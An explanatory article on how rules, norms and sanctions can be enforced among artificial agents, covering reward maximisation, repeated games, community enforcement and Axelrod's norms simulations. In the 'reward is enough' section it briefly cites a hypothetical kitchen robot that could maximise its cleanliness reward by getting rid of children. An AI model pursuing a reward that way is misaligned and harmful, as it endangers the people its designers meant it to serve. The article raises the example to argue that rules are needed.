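# How rules are enforced in societies of artificial agents, and how an agent can bind itself

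## What does it mean to enforce a rule among artificial agents?

An artificial agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Examples include trading programs, warehouse robots and software assistants that book travel or write code. Several agents sharing an environment form a multi-agent system. Such systems need rules for much the same reasons human groups do, because the agents compete for resources, depend on one another's work and can gain at one another's expense. *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems* (Hollander and Wu, 2011) uses a term from sociology, "social control", for the problem of keeping the whole system working well while leaving each agent its freedom. Social control is hardest in open systems, where agents with different designs and goals come and go and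 nobody can predict how they will interact.

Enforcement is whatever makes agents keep a rule when they would otherwise gain by breaking it. An agent with a goal of its own will sometimes do better by breaking a rule, and if it always chooses the action that brings the most reward, it will break the rule in those cases.

Most of the experiments concern one of two kinds of agent. The first, a learning agent, improves by reinforcement learning. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many thousands of steps it shifts towards the actions that led to more total reward, including later rewards. It need not represent rules internally. A rule affects it only by changing its rewards or the actions that the environment lets it take.

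In a language-model agent, a large language model receives instructions, a description of the situation and the results of earlier actions, then writes a reply. The surrounding software turns that reply into an action, such as a message to another agent or a call to a payment system. Because the agent works through text, people can state a rule to it in a sentence. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train these models too, but the agent usually receives no reward while it works. It acts on the text it is given and whatever dispositions it acquired in training, so researchers have to find out by experiment how far it behaves like a reward maximiser.

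### The "reward is enough" dispute

The puzzle about rules came up in a debate over the nature of intelligence. In 2021 the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton published *Reward is enough*. They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise the reward of an agent acting in its environment. Perception, language and social intelligence would arise because they help an agent collect more reward. According to *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022), the four researchers saw no need for a special social mechanism, because each agent can treat the others as part of its environment.

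The research programme is still active. Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton has left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start his own laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

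Silver and colleagues imagined a kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness and which, to earn it, learns to recognise dirty utensils and to encourage children to make less mess. In one of the replies, *Reward is not enough*, Vacslav Glukhov (2022), an AI researcher at JPMorgan Chase, objected that the robot could also earn the reward by getting rid of the children. Somebody therefore has to give it rules, and the more the robot can do, the more rules it needs. Glukhov grants that a designer could write these rules into the reward or build them into the kitchen. But then an intelligent human outside the system has to write the rules, and check them again whenever a new pet or child joins the household.

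Glukhov ranks the constraints in a society of agents by strictness, with rules of the game the strictest, norms softer and customs the softest. Glukhov argues that a group is better off with such a hierarchy, because rigid constraints fail when circumstances change and overly flexible ones give the group no way to build up knowledge. But breaking a rule can be rewarding. Glukhov infers that if agents maximise reward, breaking the rule should then be optimal, and the reward-maximisation hypothesis "cannot explain the existence of rules, norms and customs". Rules need enforcement, both between agents and within a single agent that has to hold itself to a commitment. Glukhov wrote that it was not yet clear how either kind of enforcement could arise among artificial agents, and that hypotheses conflict even for human societies, citing North, Wallis and Weingast's history of violence and social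 order.

The inference looks too quick, because a violation can bring a reward without being optimal. An agent that gains three units today but loses ten tomorrow, because the others stop trading with it, has not maximised its reward. A defender of the hypothesis would say that the others' reactions are part of the environment, that the agent learns to expect them, and that keeping the rule then yields the highest total reward. Some formal work supports this. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, analyses norms that specify how each agent acts on a signal from the environment, roughly as drivers act on a traffic light, and describes conditions under which following such a norm is consistent with maximising one's own expected reward. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents experiments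 in which a training method reshapes learning agents' rewards according to reputation, and the agents come to cooperate.

In that method, though, the designers put reputation into the reward, which is close to what Glukhov said somebody would have to do. The defence works wherever breaking a rule has bad enough consequences for the violator, but it doesn't settle where those consequences come from. Other agents must notice the violation and react to it, and reacting may not benefit them either.

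Vamplew and colleagues accept that agents maximise reward but deny that a single number can represent everything an agent cares about. In their account, following social norms is one drive among several, alongside hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. If an agent adds these drives together with fixed weights, a large enough gain in the others will always outweigh breaking a norm. An agent might instead rank keeping a rule above every other consideration and compare gains only among the options that keep it. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering, and Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single reward number can represent it in general.

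### Rules, norms, conventions and sanctions

Glukhov's ranking is based on strictness. Researchers on multi-agent systems more often ask who expects a behaviour and who enforces it. A rule, in the broadest sense, is a written or unwritten standard that permits, requires or forbids actions. A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and may themselves enforce.

Hollander and Wu found that legal theorists use "norm" for a rule that a ruling body lays down and backs with sanctions, sociologists for a rule that most of a group considers valid and enforces socially, and game theorists for a successful behaviour that most of a population has adopted. So when a game theorist reports that a norm has emerged in a simulation, this may mean only that the share of agents with the same strategy has passed some threshold, not that the agents expect anything of one another.

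A convention is a norm that each agent wants to follow as long as the others do. Hollander and Wu give the example of an autonomous car on a highway. It could drive on the left or the right, but once the other cars have settled on a side, a car that picks the other one will crash, so no police are needed. The crash is not a sanction, because nobody imposes it on the car for breaking a rule.

A sanction is a penalty imposed on an agent for breaking a rule. Many authors also count rewards for compliance as sanctions, but the word usually means punishment. In artificial systems, a sanction usually takes away some resource that the agent needs for its goal. It can also work through reputation, with each agent keeping a score for each of the others and refusing to deal with those whose score falls too low.

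A reward maximiser treats a sanction as a loss that it may or may not incur. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework by Fagundes and colleagues in which a self-interested agent compares the expected value of complying with that of violating, taking into account the size of the sanction and the chance of detection. In the simplest version, the agent gains *g* from a violation and loses *s* if the enforcers detect it, which happens with probability *p*. The agent complies when *p* × *s* is greater than *g*. If the enforcers catch half of all violations, a fine of 10 deters a violation worth 3, because the expected loss is 5. If they catch only a quarter, the expected loss is 2.5 and the agent breaks the rule.

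The agent must also have some idea of *p* and *s*. A learning agent typically gets it by breaking the rule and being punished, which is slow when detection is rare. Among humans, crime persists in some places even though, on Glukhov's reading of the evidence, lawful alternatives pay much better over a lifetime. This is hard to reconcile with either the idea that people maximise a single reward or the expectation that a well-chosen fine is enough to enforce a rule.

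### Two games

Enforcement matters most in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya et al., 2025) begins its study of language-model agents from the premise that, without a mechanism to deter defection, agents free-ride on those who cooperate and discourage them from cooperating.

The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

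| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A earns one unit more by defecting in either case, and the same holds for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. This makes the outcome stable, but not necessarily good. The highway has two equilibria, everyone on the left and everyone on the right, and a convention picks one of them. A convention cannot pick mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation is not an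 equilibrium. A shared signal does not help either if the agents play only once, because defecting still earns one unit more whatever the signal. For cooperation to be an equilibrium, either the payoffs have to change or the agents have to meet again.

A sanction changes the payoffs. If every defector loses *s*, defecting yields 3 − *s* instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 − *s* instead of 1 against a defector. Once *s* exceeds 1, cooperating is better in both cases and mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. If the enforcers detect defection only with probability *p*, then *p* × *s* must exceed 1.

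The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of *n* players receives an endowment *e* and contributes some part of it, *c*, to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *r* and divides it equally among all the players, whether they contributed or not. A player's payoff is

*e* − *c* + (*r*/*n*) × total contributions.

With four players, 10 units each and a multiplier of 2, *r*/*n* is one half. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 40 and each player ends with 10 − 10 + 20 = 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the pot holds 30 and each player's share is 15, so the free-rider ends with 25 and the contributors with 15. If only one player contributes everything and the others nothing, that player ends with 5.

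Each unit contributed costs its owner 1 and returns only a half, although it brings the group 2. Contributing nothing is therefore the best choice whatever the others do, and universal free-riding is the only Nash equilibrium. The dilemma exists whenever *r* lies between 1 and *n*. With a multiplier of 5 in a group of four, each unit would return 1.25 to its owner, and the players would need no enforcement. With a multiplier of 2, a fine of more than 5, imposed with certainty on anyone who keeps back the whole endowment, would make contributing the better choice. But Hollander and Wu observe that sanctioning often leaves the agent that does it worse off. If the loss is too great, agents will not sanction and the behaviour never stabilises.

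Both games assume that a single number represents what each player gets. Such games always have at least one Nash equilibrium, provided that the choices are finite and players may randomise. Vamplew and colleagues note that this is no longer guaranteed when each agent has several separate objectives. A designer who gives agents several objectives therefore cannot assume that a stable pattern of behaviour exists.

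### Preventing violations, punishing them, and who does it

A designer can sometimes make defection impossible instead of punishing it. Yan and colleagues distinguish regimented enforcement, or prevention, in which agents cannot violate the norm, from regulated enforcement, in which they can but may be punished for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a sanction changes the payoffs in the table, while prevention removes the row and column for defection. A payment system prevents overspending if it refuses any transfer above a limit, and sanctions it if it allows the transfer and then suspends the account. Prevention works regardless of the agent's motives or how likely it thinks punishment is. However, it limits the agent's autonomy, and Hollander and Wu report a common view among people who study social change that violations sometimes lead a system to a better solution than the current norm.

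Enforcement also differs in who carries it out. An institution may enforce norms as a single authority over all the agents, though Yan and colleagues consider central control impractical in large and widely distributed systems. Peers may enforce them by watching one another or by having some agents act as police. An agent may also enforce a norm on itself. Each of these enforcers can use prevention or sanctions. For instance, an agent built on the NoA architecture prevents its own violations by filtering out any action that would violate a norm it has adopted.

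Yan and colleagues call this last approach "self-enforcement", which can be confused with the economics term "self-enforcing". In economics, a rule is self-enforcing when each party has reason to keep it, given what the others will do, without an outside enforcer. Driving on the right is self-enforcing, and drivers don't need to discipline themselves to do it.

Hollander and Wu describe how other agents sanction a newcomer until it has internalised the norm, after which it mostly polices itself. People may do this through emotions such as guilt. In software, the designer usually just lowers the agent's payoff for the forbidden action, which makes it hard to distinguish an agent that enforces a norm on itself from one whose designer gave it different preferences.

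A short program by Yan and colleagues shows how these parts work together. It is written in a programming language for norms that they extended to express sanctions separately, and it has two agents, Alice and Bob. When a certain reading in the system exceeds 5, Alice has three seconds to bring about a required state. In their example, the reading is 20 and Alice misses the deadline. Because she is not in an emergency, the program creates a fine of 20. A further condition multiplies the fine by ten and obliges Bob to collect the 200 within two seconds. If Bob fails, his own sanction is removal from the system, although no norm in the program obliges anyone to remove him.

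## How can a rule hold when nobody stands outside to enforce it?

Two agents that will probably meet again can each base their later behavior on what the other does now. An agent that defects may then lose more in later rounds than it gains immediately, so a rule of cooperation can become self-enforcing.

### Repeating the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that after each round the agents play another with a fixed probability *d*, called the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *d*), so a *d* of 0.9 means ten rounds on average. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup for repeated games between language-model agents, with the same payoffs as in the table above. Learning agents usually also give later rewards less weight than immediate ones, which has the same effect as a lower *d*.

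Let both agents use a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect in every later round. If neither defects, each expects

2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2/(1 − *d*).

An agent that defects in the first round gets 3, and from then on both defect and it gets 1 a round:

3 + *d* + *d*² + … = 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying by 1 − *d* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*d*, or *d* ≥ 1/2. With a *d* of 0.9, cooperation is worth 20 and defection 12. With a *d* of 0.25, cooperation is worth about 2.7 and defection about 3.3, so the rule does not hold. The condition is the same for an agent that waits until a later round to defect, because the expected future is the same from every round.

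The threat also has to be credible. Suppose both agents depend on a server, and B threatens to shut it down if A defects. If A believes the threat, A cooperates and B never has to act, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But once A has defected, B would hurt itself by shutting down the server and gain nothing. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because its strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points reached only after an agent breaks the rule. Grim trigger meets this requirement because after a defection each agent expects the other to defect forever, and against a defector it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

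Other punishments leave the punisher worse off, so the punisher needs a reason to carry them out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describe a chain of threats in which the others punish anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that failure, and so on. When agents discount the future, each punishment in the chain may have to be harsher than the last, which may be impossible. In their own construction for two players, both hold down each other's payoffs for a fixed number of rounds, then cooperate again. In larger groups, those who punished get a reward afterwards.

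### The folk theorem

The general result is called the folk theorem because economists knew it before anybody published a proof. Suppose a pattern of play could produce average payoffs that give each player more than it could secure if all the others tried to hold it down. If *d* is close enough to 1, some subgame perfect equilibrium yields those payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this for two players, and for larger groups under a technical condition that makes it possible to reward punishers.

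In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can always secure 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 2, qualifies. So does a pattern in which both cooperate for two rounds and B alone defects in every third. A then averages 4/3 and B averages 7/3, and A accepts this because it would otherwise get 1. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, whatever *d* is. In a prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, it is the only equilibrium when *d* is below 1/2, but there are many others when *d* is 1/2.

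So a lopsided rule can be as self-enforcing as a fair one, and the theorem doesn't predict which will arise. Dal Bó and Fréchette note in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that Fudenberg and Maskin themselves later called the theory "somewhat disappointing" for its lack of sharp predictions.

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had people play prisoner's dilemmas that either ended at random or had a fixed length, and found that the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as subjects gained experience. Their later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), pools many such experiments and finds that cooperation is more likely where it can be an equilibrium, but that even there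 people often fail to reach it.

### Strangers who rarely meet again

Grim trigger relies on the victim meeting the violator again. In a large population that may never happen, and Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation from repeated play deteriorated drastically when partners changed.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extended the theory to agents who keep changing partners, so that the sanction for cheating one agent comes from others. In the hardest case, agents know only their own experience. Each cooperates until a partner defects on it, then defects against everybody. If A cheats B, B defects on its next partner, who defects on the next, and the defection eventually reaches A. The number of defectors grows exponentially at first, so defection takes only roughly twice as long to spread through a million agents as through a thousand. According to *Cooperation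 in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), the condition on *d* therefore tightens only with the logarithm of the population.

The scheme can fail at B, whose next partner is almost certainly still cooperating. B may prefer to keep cooperating too, to slow the spread of defection. To make B defect, cooperating with a defector must bring a very large loss, and Northwestern University's *Lecture 16* (2023) notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows. In 1994 the economist Glenn Ellison found a solution. In one version, a random public signal occasionally restarts cooperation, which softens the punishment until an agent is just indifferent about being the first to defect. An agent that has already met a defector then prefers to defect in turn, because it has less to lose when defection is already spreading.

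Ellison's version survives rare, independent mistakes, but not agents that always defect. Wolitzky reports a result he proved with Takuo Sugaya. If each agent has a small independent chance of being a permanent defector, then in a large enough anonymous population every Nash equilibrium yields average payoffs close to those of universal defection, however high *d* is. A population with 101 permanent defectors behaves almost exactly like one with 100, so an ordinary agent that also always defects faces almost no consequences. This is a problem for open systems, where nobody can keep out every malicious or badly designed agent.

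Being able to recognise one another helps agents enforce a rule, but it isn't enough when each pair meets only rarely. Agents that meet often can play grim trigger with each partner separately, cooperating until that partner defects and never cooperating with it again. When meetings are rare, an agent still learns only whether its current partner cooperated, so it needs about as many rounds as there are agents to learn about them all. By then, punishment comes too late to matter. Gossip can solve this because an agent can hear opinions about everybody in one conversation.

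Kandori's other main result is that any mutually beneficial outcome can again be an equilibrium if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises the labels systematically. A label lets even a stranger punish only the violator, whereas contagion eventually spreads the punishment to the whole community.

Deciding what the label should record is harder. If every defection gives an agent a bad label, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat also gets one, so agents have little reason to punish cheats. The rule could instead excuse defecting against a cheat, but then whoever updates the label must know the partner's standing, which depended on the standing of that partner's own earlier partners, and so on.

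In *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) studied when a count of each agent's own past defections can sustain cooperation. Two agents cooperate if both have counts below some threshold. Let *g* be what an agent gains by defecting on a cooperator, and *l* what it loses by cooperating with a defector, both measured relative to the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection. These strategies can form a stable equilibrium only if *g* < *l*/(1 + *l*). In the table above, *g* and *l* are both 1, so the condition fails, and in their model no record based only on an agent's own conduct would do better. With a *g* of 0.5 and an *l* of 2.5, the condition holds, and about 71% of agents can be cooperators if lives are long and errors rare. The count works only when defecting is more tempting against a defector than against a cooperator, because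 otherwise an agent with a good record has no stronger reason to defect on a defector than on anyone else.

Agents must also be unable to tamper with their records. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, lets players erase entries, as restaurants sometimes do on the review site Yelp by bribing customers. Because an agent can always erase today's entry, its prospects never get worse. It cooperates only to improve its record, and has no reason to continue once its prospects are as good as they can be. Sufficiently long-lived agents therefore defect almost all the time, although long horizons usually favour cooperation.

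A cheat can also discard its whole record by rejoining under a new name, which is easy on many online platforms. One remedy in Wolitzky's survey is for newcomers to always cooperate while established members sometimes defect on them. This makes starting over less attractive, but it also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

### Last rounds, mistakes and poor observation

In theory, even two agents with perfect memories should defect in every round if they know which round is the last. If there are ten rounds, both defect in the tenth because nothing follows it. Their choices in the ninth round then cannot affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. A random ending blocks this argument because there is always some chance of another round.

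Yet Fudenberg and Maskin note evidence that people often cooperate in long games with a known end. Each player may suspect that the other reciprocates regardless of self-interest, and even a small suspicion can make early cooperation worthwhile. A little irrationality can thus support cooperation between two players, but in an anonymous crowd, players who always defect destroy it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that varying the kind of irrationality can again produce every outcome the folk theorem allows.

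Mistakes are a more practical worry. If each of two agents using grim trigger defects by accident in 1% of rounds, they have only about a 37% chance of still cooperating after 50 rounds. A shorter punishment loses fewer rounds of cooperation and can still deter violations. With a *d* of 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection reduce a violator's expected payoff by 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is more than the 1 gained by defecting. A single round reduces it by only 0.9, which is too little to deter.

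Fixed pairs tolerate errors better than communities do, because a pair's defection does not spread to innocent third parties. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) model joint projects that can succeed only if both partners cooperate, and sometimes fail even then. Future partners see only whether a project succeeded. Among the equilibria they study, the best response is a tolerant kind of contagion, in which only some failures, picked at random, turn an agent into a defector. If eight in nine projects succeed when both partners cooperate, cooperation becomes impossible once *g* exceeds one half. With a *g* of 1, as in the table, any risk of such a project failing rules out cooperation.

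Observation gets harder still when agents see only a total, such as the pollution in a shared river. Wolitzky shows that as the group grows, one member's effect on a noisy total becomes too small to make punishment worthwhile, unless patience or the amount of information also grows. Separate evidence about each member avoids this problem, but somebody must then decide how much evidence justifies punishment. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) treats that decision as a statistical test, using anti-doping controls in sport as an example. A test that requires less evidence catches more violators but also punishes more innocent agents.

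### Punishments that both sides would rather call off

Grim trigger can fail even when it is subgame perfect. After a defection, each agent would get 1 a round from then on, when it could get 2. Both would gain by agreeing to cooperate again, and if they expect to do so, the threat no longer deters defection. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* raises this doubt about wasteful punishments in general.

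A punishment can survive renegotiation if the victim profits from it. Suppose the violator must do penance by cooperating for one round while the victim defects. The victim gets 3, more than it would get by forgiving, so it won't want to renegotiate. The violator gets 0 instead of 2. Defecting gains 1 now and loses 2*d* next round, so the rule deters if *d* ≥ 1/2. If refusing penance only postpones it by a round, accepting it is worthwhile under the same condition. In this game, a punishment that survives renegotiation requires no more patience than grim trigger and lets cooperation resume after one round. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) gives a general theorem on cooperation when punishments are not allowed to harm both players. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that almost all two-player games with patient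 enough players have an efficient equilibrium of this kind.

### Conventions, which need no punishment

Conventions, such as keeping to one side of the highway, need none of this machinery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 definition of a convention as a regularity that solves a recurring coordination problem, one where agents can coordinate in several ways for mutual benefit. Everyone conforms, everyone expects the others to, and each prefers that everybody conform provided that nearly everybody does. Some other regularity would also have worked, and all of this is common knowledge.

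Lewis thought that conventions would tend to attract sanctions, since people reproach those who frustrate their own and others' expectations. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that rational agents could follow a convention without regarding it as a norm or enforcing it. She meant this as an objection to Lewis's account of human conventions, but it seems a fair description of two programs that happen to use the same message format.

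Repetition brings the prisoner's dilemma closer to a coordination problem. If two agents each choose a strategy for the whole game, and *d* is 0.9, their expected totals are:

| | B uses grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses grim trigger** | 20, 20 | 9, 12 |
| **A always defects** | 12, 9 | 10, 10 |

Each agent now does best by choosing the same strategy as the other. The strategy they settle on depends on what they expect of each other, which the folk theorem does not determine. But on the highway, a driver who expects the others to keep right gains nothing by driving on the left even once, whereas an agent under grim trigger would still gain 1 from a single defection and is deterred only by the punishment it expects afterwards.

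## Who will pay the cost of punishing?

In a pair, an agent can punish a defector by no longer cooperating with it. In a larger group, withdrawing cooperation also hurts the members who kept the rule, so it makes more sense to punish only the violator, for instance with a fine. But some agent has to supply the resources to impose the fine and risk retaliation.

Suppose three of the four players in the public goods game contribute all 10 of their units and the fourth contributes nothing. The contributors end the round with 15 each. One of them then pays 2 units to fine the free-rider, who contributes everything in the next round, so each player gets 20. Over the two rounds the punisher earns 13 + 20 = 33 and the other two contributors earn 35 each. If nobody had punished and the free-riding had continued, all three would have earned 30. The punisher therefore gains 3 units by punishing, but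 would have gained 5 if another contributor had done it instead.

The other two contributors are second-order free-riders, because they follow the rule but leave the cost of punishing violators to others. If every contributor waits for another to punish, nobody does, and the original free-riding continues.

The philosopher Francesco Guala (2012) separates two costs of punishing in *Reciprocity*. The absolute cost is the fee itself, 2 units in the example, which a self-interested agent will pay only if it expects to get it back. The relative cost is how far the punisher falls behind those who did not punish, also 2 units. The relative cost matters whenever agents copy whoever earns the most, because punishers can then die out even though punishing leaves them better off than before.

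### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). The simulation has 20 agents, and two numbers between 0 and 1 make up each agent's strategy. Boldness is its readiness to defect, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. Each can take eight values: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The game runs as follows:

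1. An agent gets an opportunity to defect. The program draws a random number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that any given other agent will see the defection. The agent knows *S*.
2. The agent defects if its boldness is greater than *S*. It then gains 3, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1.
3. Each agent that saw the defection decides whether to punish. A punisher pays 2, and the defector loses 9.

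Each agent gets one such opportunity per round, and four rounds make a generation. Agents whose total payoff is at least one standard deviation above the average then leave two offspring with the same strategy. Those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. The program stores each strategy as six binary digits and has a 1% chance of flipping each digit when it copies an agent, so new strategies keep appearing.

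If everybody in this game always punishes, an average of 3.8 agents punish a defection with an *S* of 0.2, and the defector gains 3 units but loses about 34. Defecting is then worthwhile only if *S* is below 1/57. But if everybody defects at every opportunity, an agent that punishes every defection it sees loses about 19 units a round by doing so, and an agent that never punishes avoids this loss. Vengefulness therefore tends to fall. Once it is low enough, boldness rises, and each agent ends up gaining 3 units a round from its own defection and losing 19 from the others', for a total of −16, compared with 0 if nobody defected.

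Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each, and got three completely different outcomes, but concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed. They also showed that only one state is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no single agent with a different strategy can do as well as the rest. In that state, every agent has a boldness of 1 and a vengefulness of 0.

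### Punishing those who fail to punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of also punishing those who fail to punish violators. In the second version of the game, when an agent sees a defection and lets it pass, each agent that notices may punish the bystander, who then loses 9 while the punisher loses 2. The chance of noticing is again *S*, and an agent's vengefulness governs both kinds of punishment. In all five of Axelrod's runs, the agents came to punish reliably and hardly ever defected. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

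Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations, but over longer periods the norm usually collapsed. It collapses because the metanorm first makes boldness very low. Agents then defect only when hardly anybody is likely to see it, and a failure to punish is just as unlikely to be seen. Suppose *S* is 0.01 and everyone else is fully vengeful. An agent that ignores a defection can expect to lose 18 × 0.01 × 9 = 1.62, which is less than the 2 it would lose by punishing. Forgiving agents therefore do better, average vengefulness falls, and ignoring defections becomes even safer.

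Chance can have the same effect. When nobody defects, vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so it can drift downwards. By the time somebody defects, there may be too few punishers left.

The outcome also changed with settings that Axelrod had chosen more or less arbitrarily:

| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | The norm collapses much sooner and recovers less often |
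| Cost and severity of punishing non-punishers cut to a tenth | The norm collapses quickly |
| The better-paid of two randomly chosen agents reproduces | The norm collapses quickly and almost permanently |
| Temptation of 10 instead of 3 | The norm holds in almost every run |

The second change seems the more realistic. In the original game an agent could gain 3 from a defection in a round but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish, whereas people who grumble at a latecomer seldom grumble as much at colleagues who kept quiet. The strangest result is that the norm is easier to keep up in this model when some agents keep breaking it than when nobody does. Greater temptation makes agents defect a little more often and more openly, which gives the others more chances to catch those who don't punish.

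A more basic weakness is that one number governs how an agent punishes both defectors and non-punishers. An agent that punished only defectors would avoid the payoff loss from enforcing the metanorm, and no further norm would stop it. Axelrod's design rules out this free-riding by assumption, and Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last if the two kinds of punishment were separate.

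Computer scientists have since tried to make the model work in real networks. In *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues replace evolution with learning, because evolution requires somebody who can see every agent's score and because its randomness helps to destroy the norm. Each agent tracks what it has gained or lost by defecting, punishing and failing to punish. After each round it adjusts its boldness and vengefulness by at most 1/7, and by less when the gains or losses are small.

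Mahmoud and colleagues also let the punishment vary. An agent looks at both the number of a violator's recent defections and their share of its decisions, and punishes repeat offenders more heavily. Lighter punishment for the rest avoids waste, since a heavier punishment also lowers the punisher's own payoff more. In their example, a file-sharing network blocks members who download without uploading. A short block may be enough for some members, and a longer one would needlessly deprive the network of their files. Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice judge a violator's record by reputation, which Mahmoud and colleagues report makes up for the lack of direct experience. A later paper, *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015), lets agents punish a non-punisher only if they saw the original defection themselves.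 The learning version still makes Axelrod's assumption, using a single vengefulness for both kinds of punishment.

### How punishers could survive competition

Biologists and anthropologists have a similar problem explaining how punishment evolved in humans. Punishers who make sacrifices for the group should leave fewer descendants, or attract fewer imitators, than cooperators who don't punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) add that private benefits from punishing do not solve the problem. If punishers gain more than they lose, they may spread at first, but Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that such punishers cannot become more than moderately common.

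The same 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, analysed a "moralistic" strategy that closes the gap in Axelrod's design. Moralists cooperate, and they punish anyone who doesn't cooperate, anyone who fails to punish a non-cooperator, and anyone who fails to punish a non-punisher. Once moralists are common, no individual gains by failing to cooperate or punish. Warnakulasuriya et al. started from this model in their study of language-model agents.

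The argument holds whether or not the behaviour is useful, which is why the title includes "(or anything else)". A rule is just as stable if moralists punish everyone who doesn't wear a tie, or everyone who contributes to a common pot. Punishment therefore worsens the folk theorem's problem of too many equilibria. As Guala notes, a group of aggressive moralists could stop a community from adopting a better practice merely because it departs from what they consider correct.

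Competition between groups is one way to choose among these equilibria. If groups that punish free-riders cooperate more, they may grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. Biologists had long doubted that such group selection could support cooperation, because defectors do better than cooperators within every group. In 2003 Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson pointed out that contributing requires a sacrifice in every round, however many others contribute, whereas punishing requires one only when somebody defects. If punishment has reduced defection to one case in a hundred, punishers' disadvantage against cooperators who don't punish is about a hundredth of what it would be if everybody defected, and weak competition between groups can outweigh it. In their simulations, punishment sustained cooperation in much larger groups than group selection could on its own.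 The groups must remain different from one another, though, and a steady flow of newcomers with other habits removes the advantage of groups that punish.

This explains how punishment persists better than it explains how punishment begins. The first few punishers lose the most because they have so many defectors to punish. *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew, 2007) describes a model by the biologist Christoph Hauert and colleagues that avoids this problem by letting individuals opt out of the joint project and live on a modest fixed income. Once defectors have nobody left to exploit, these loners do better than they do and take over. Cooperators and punishers can then start again among the loners, where there are few defectors to punish.

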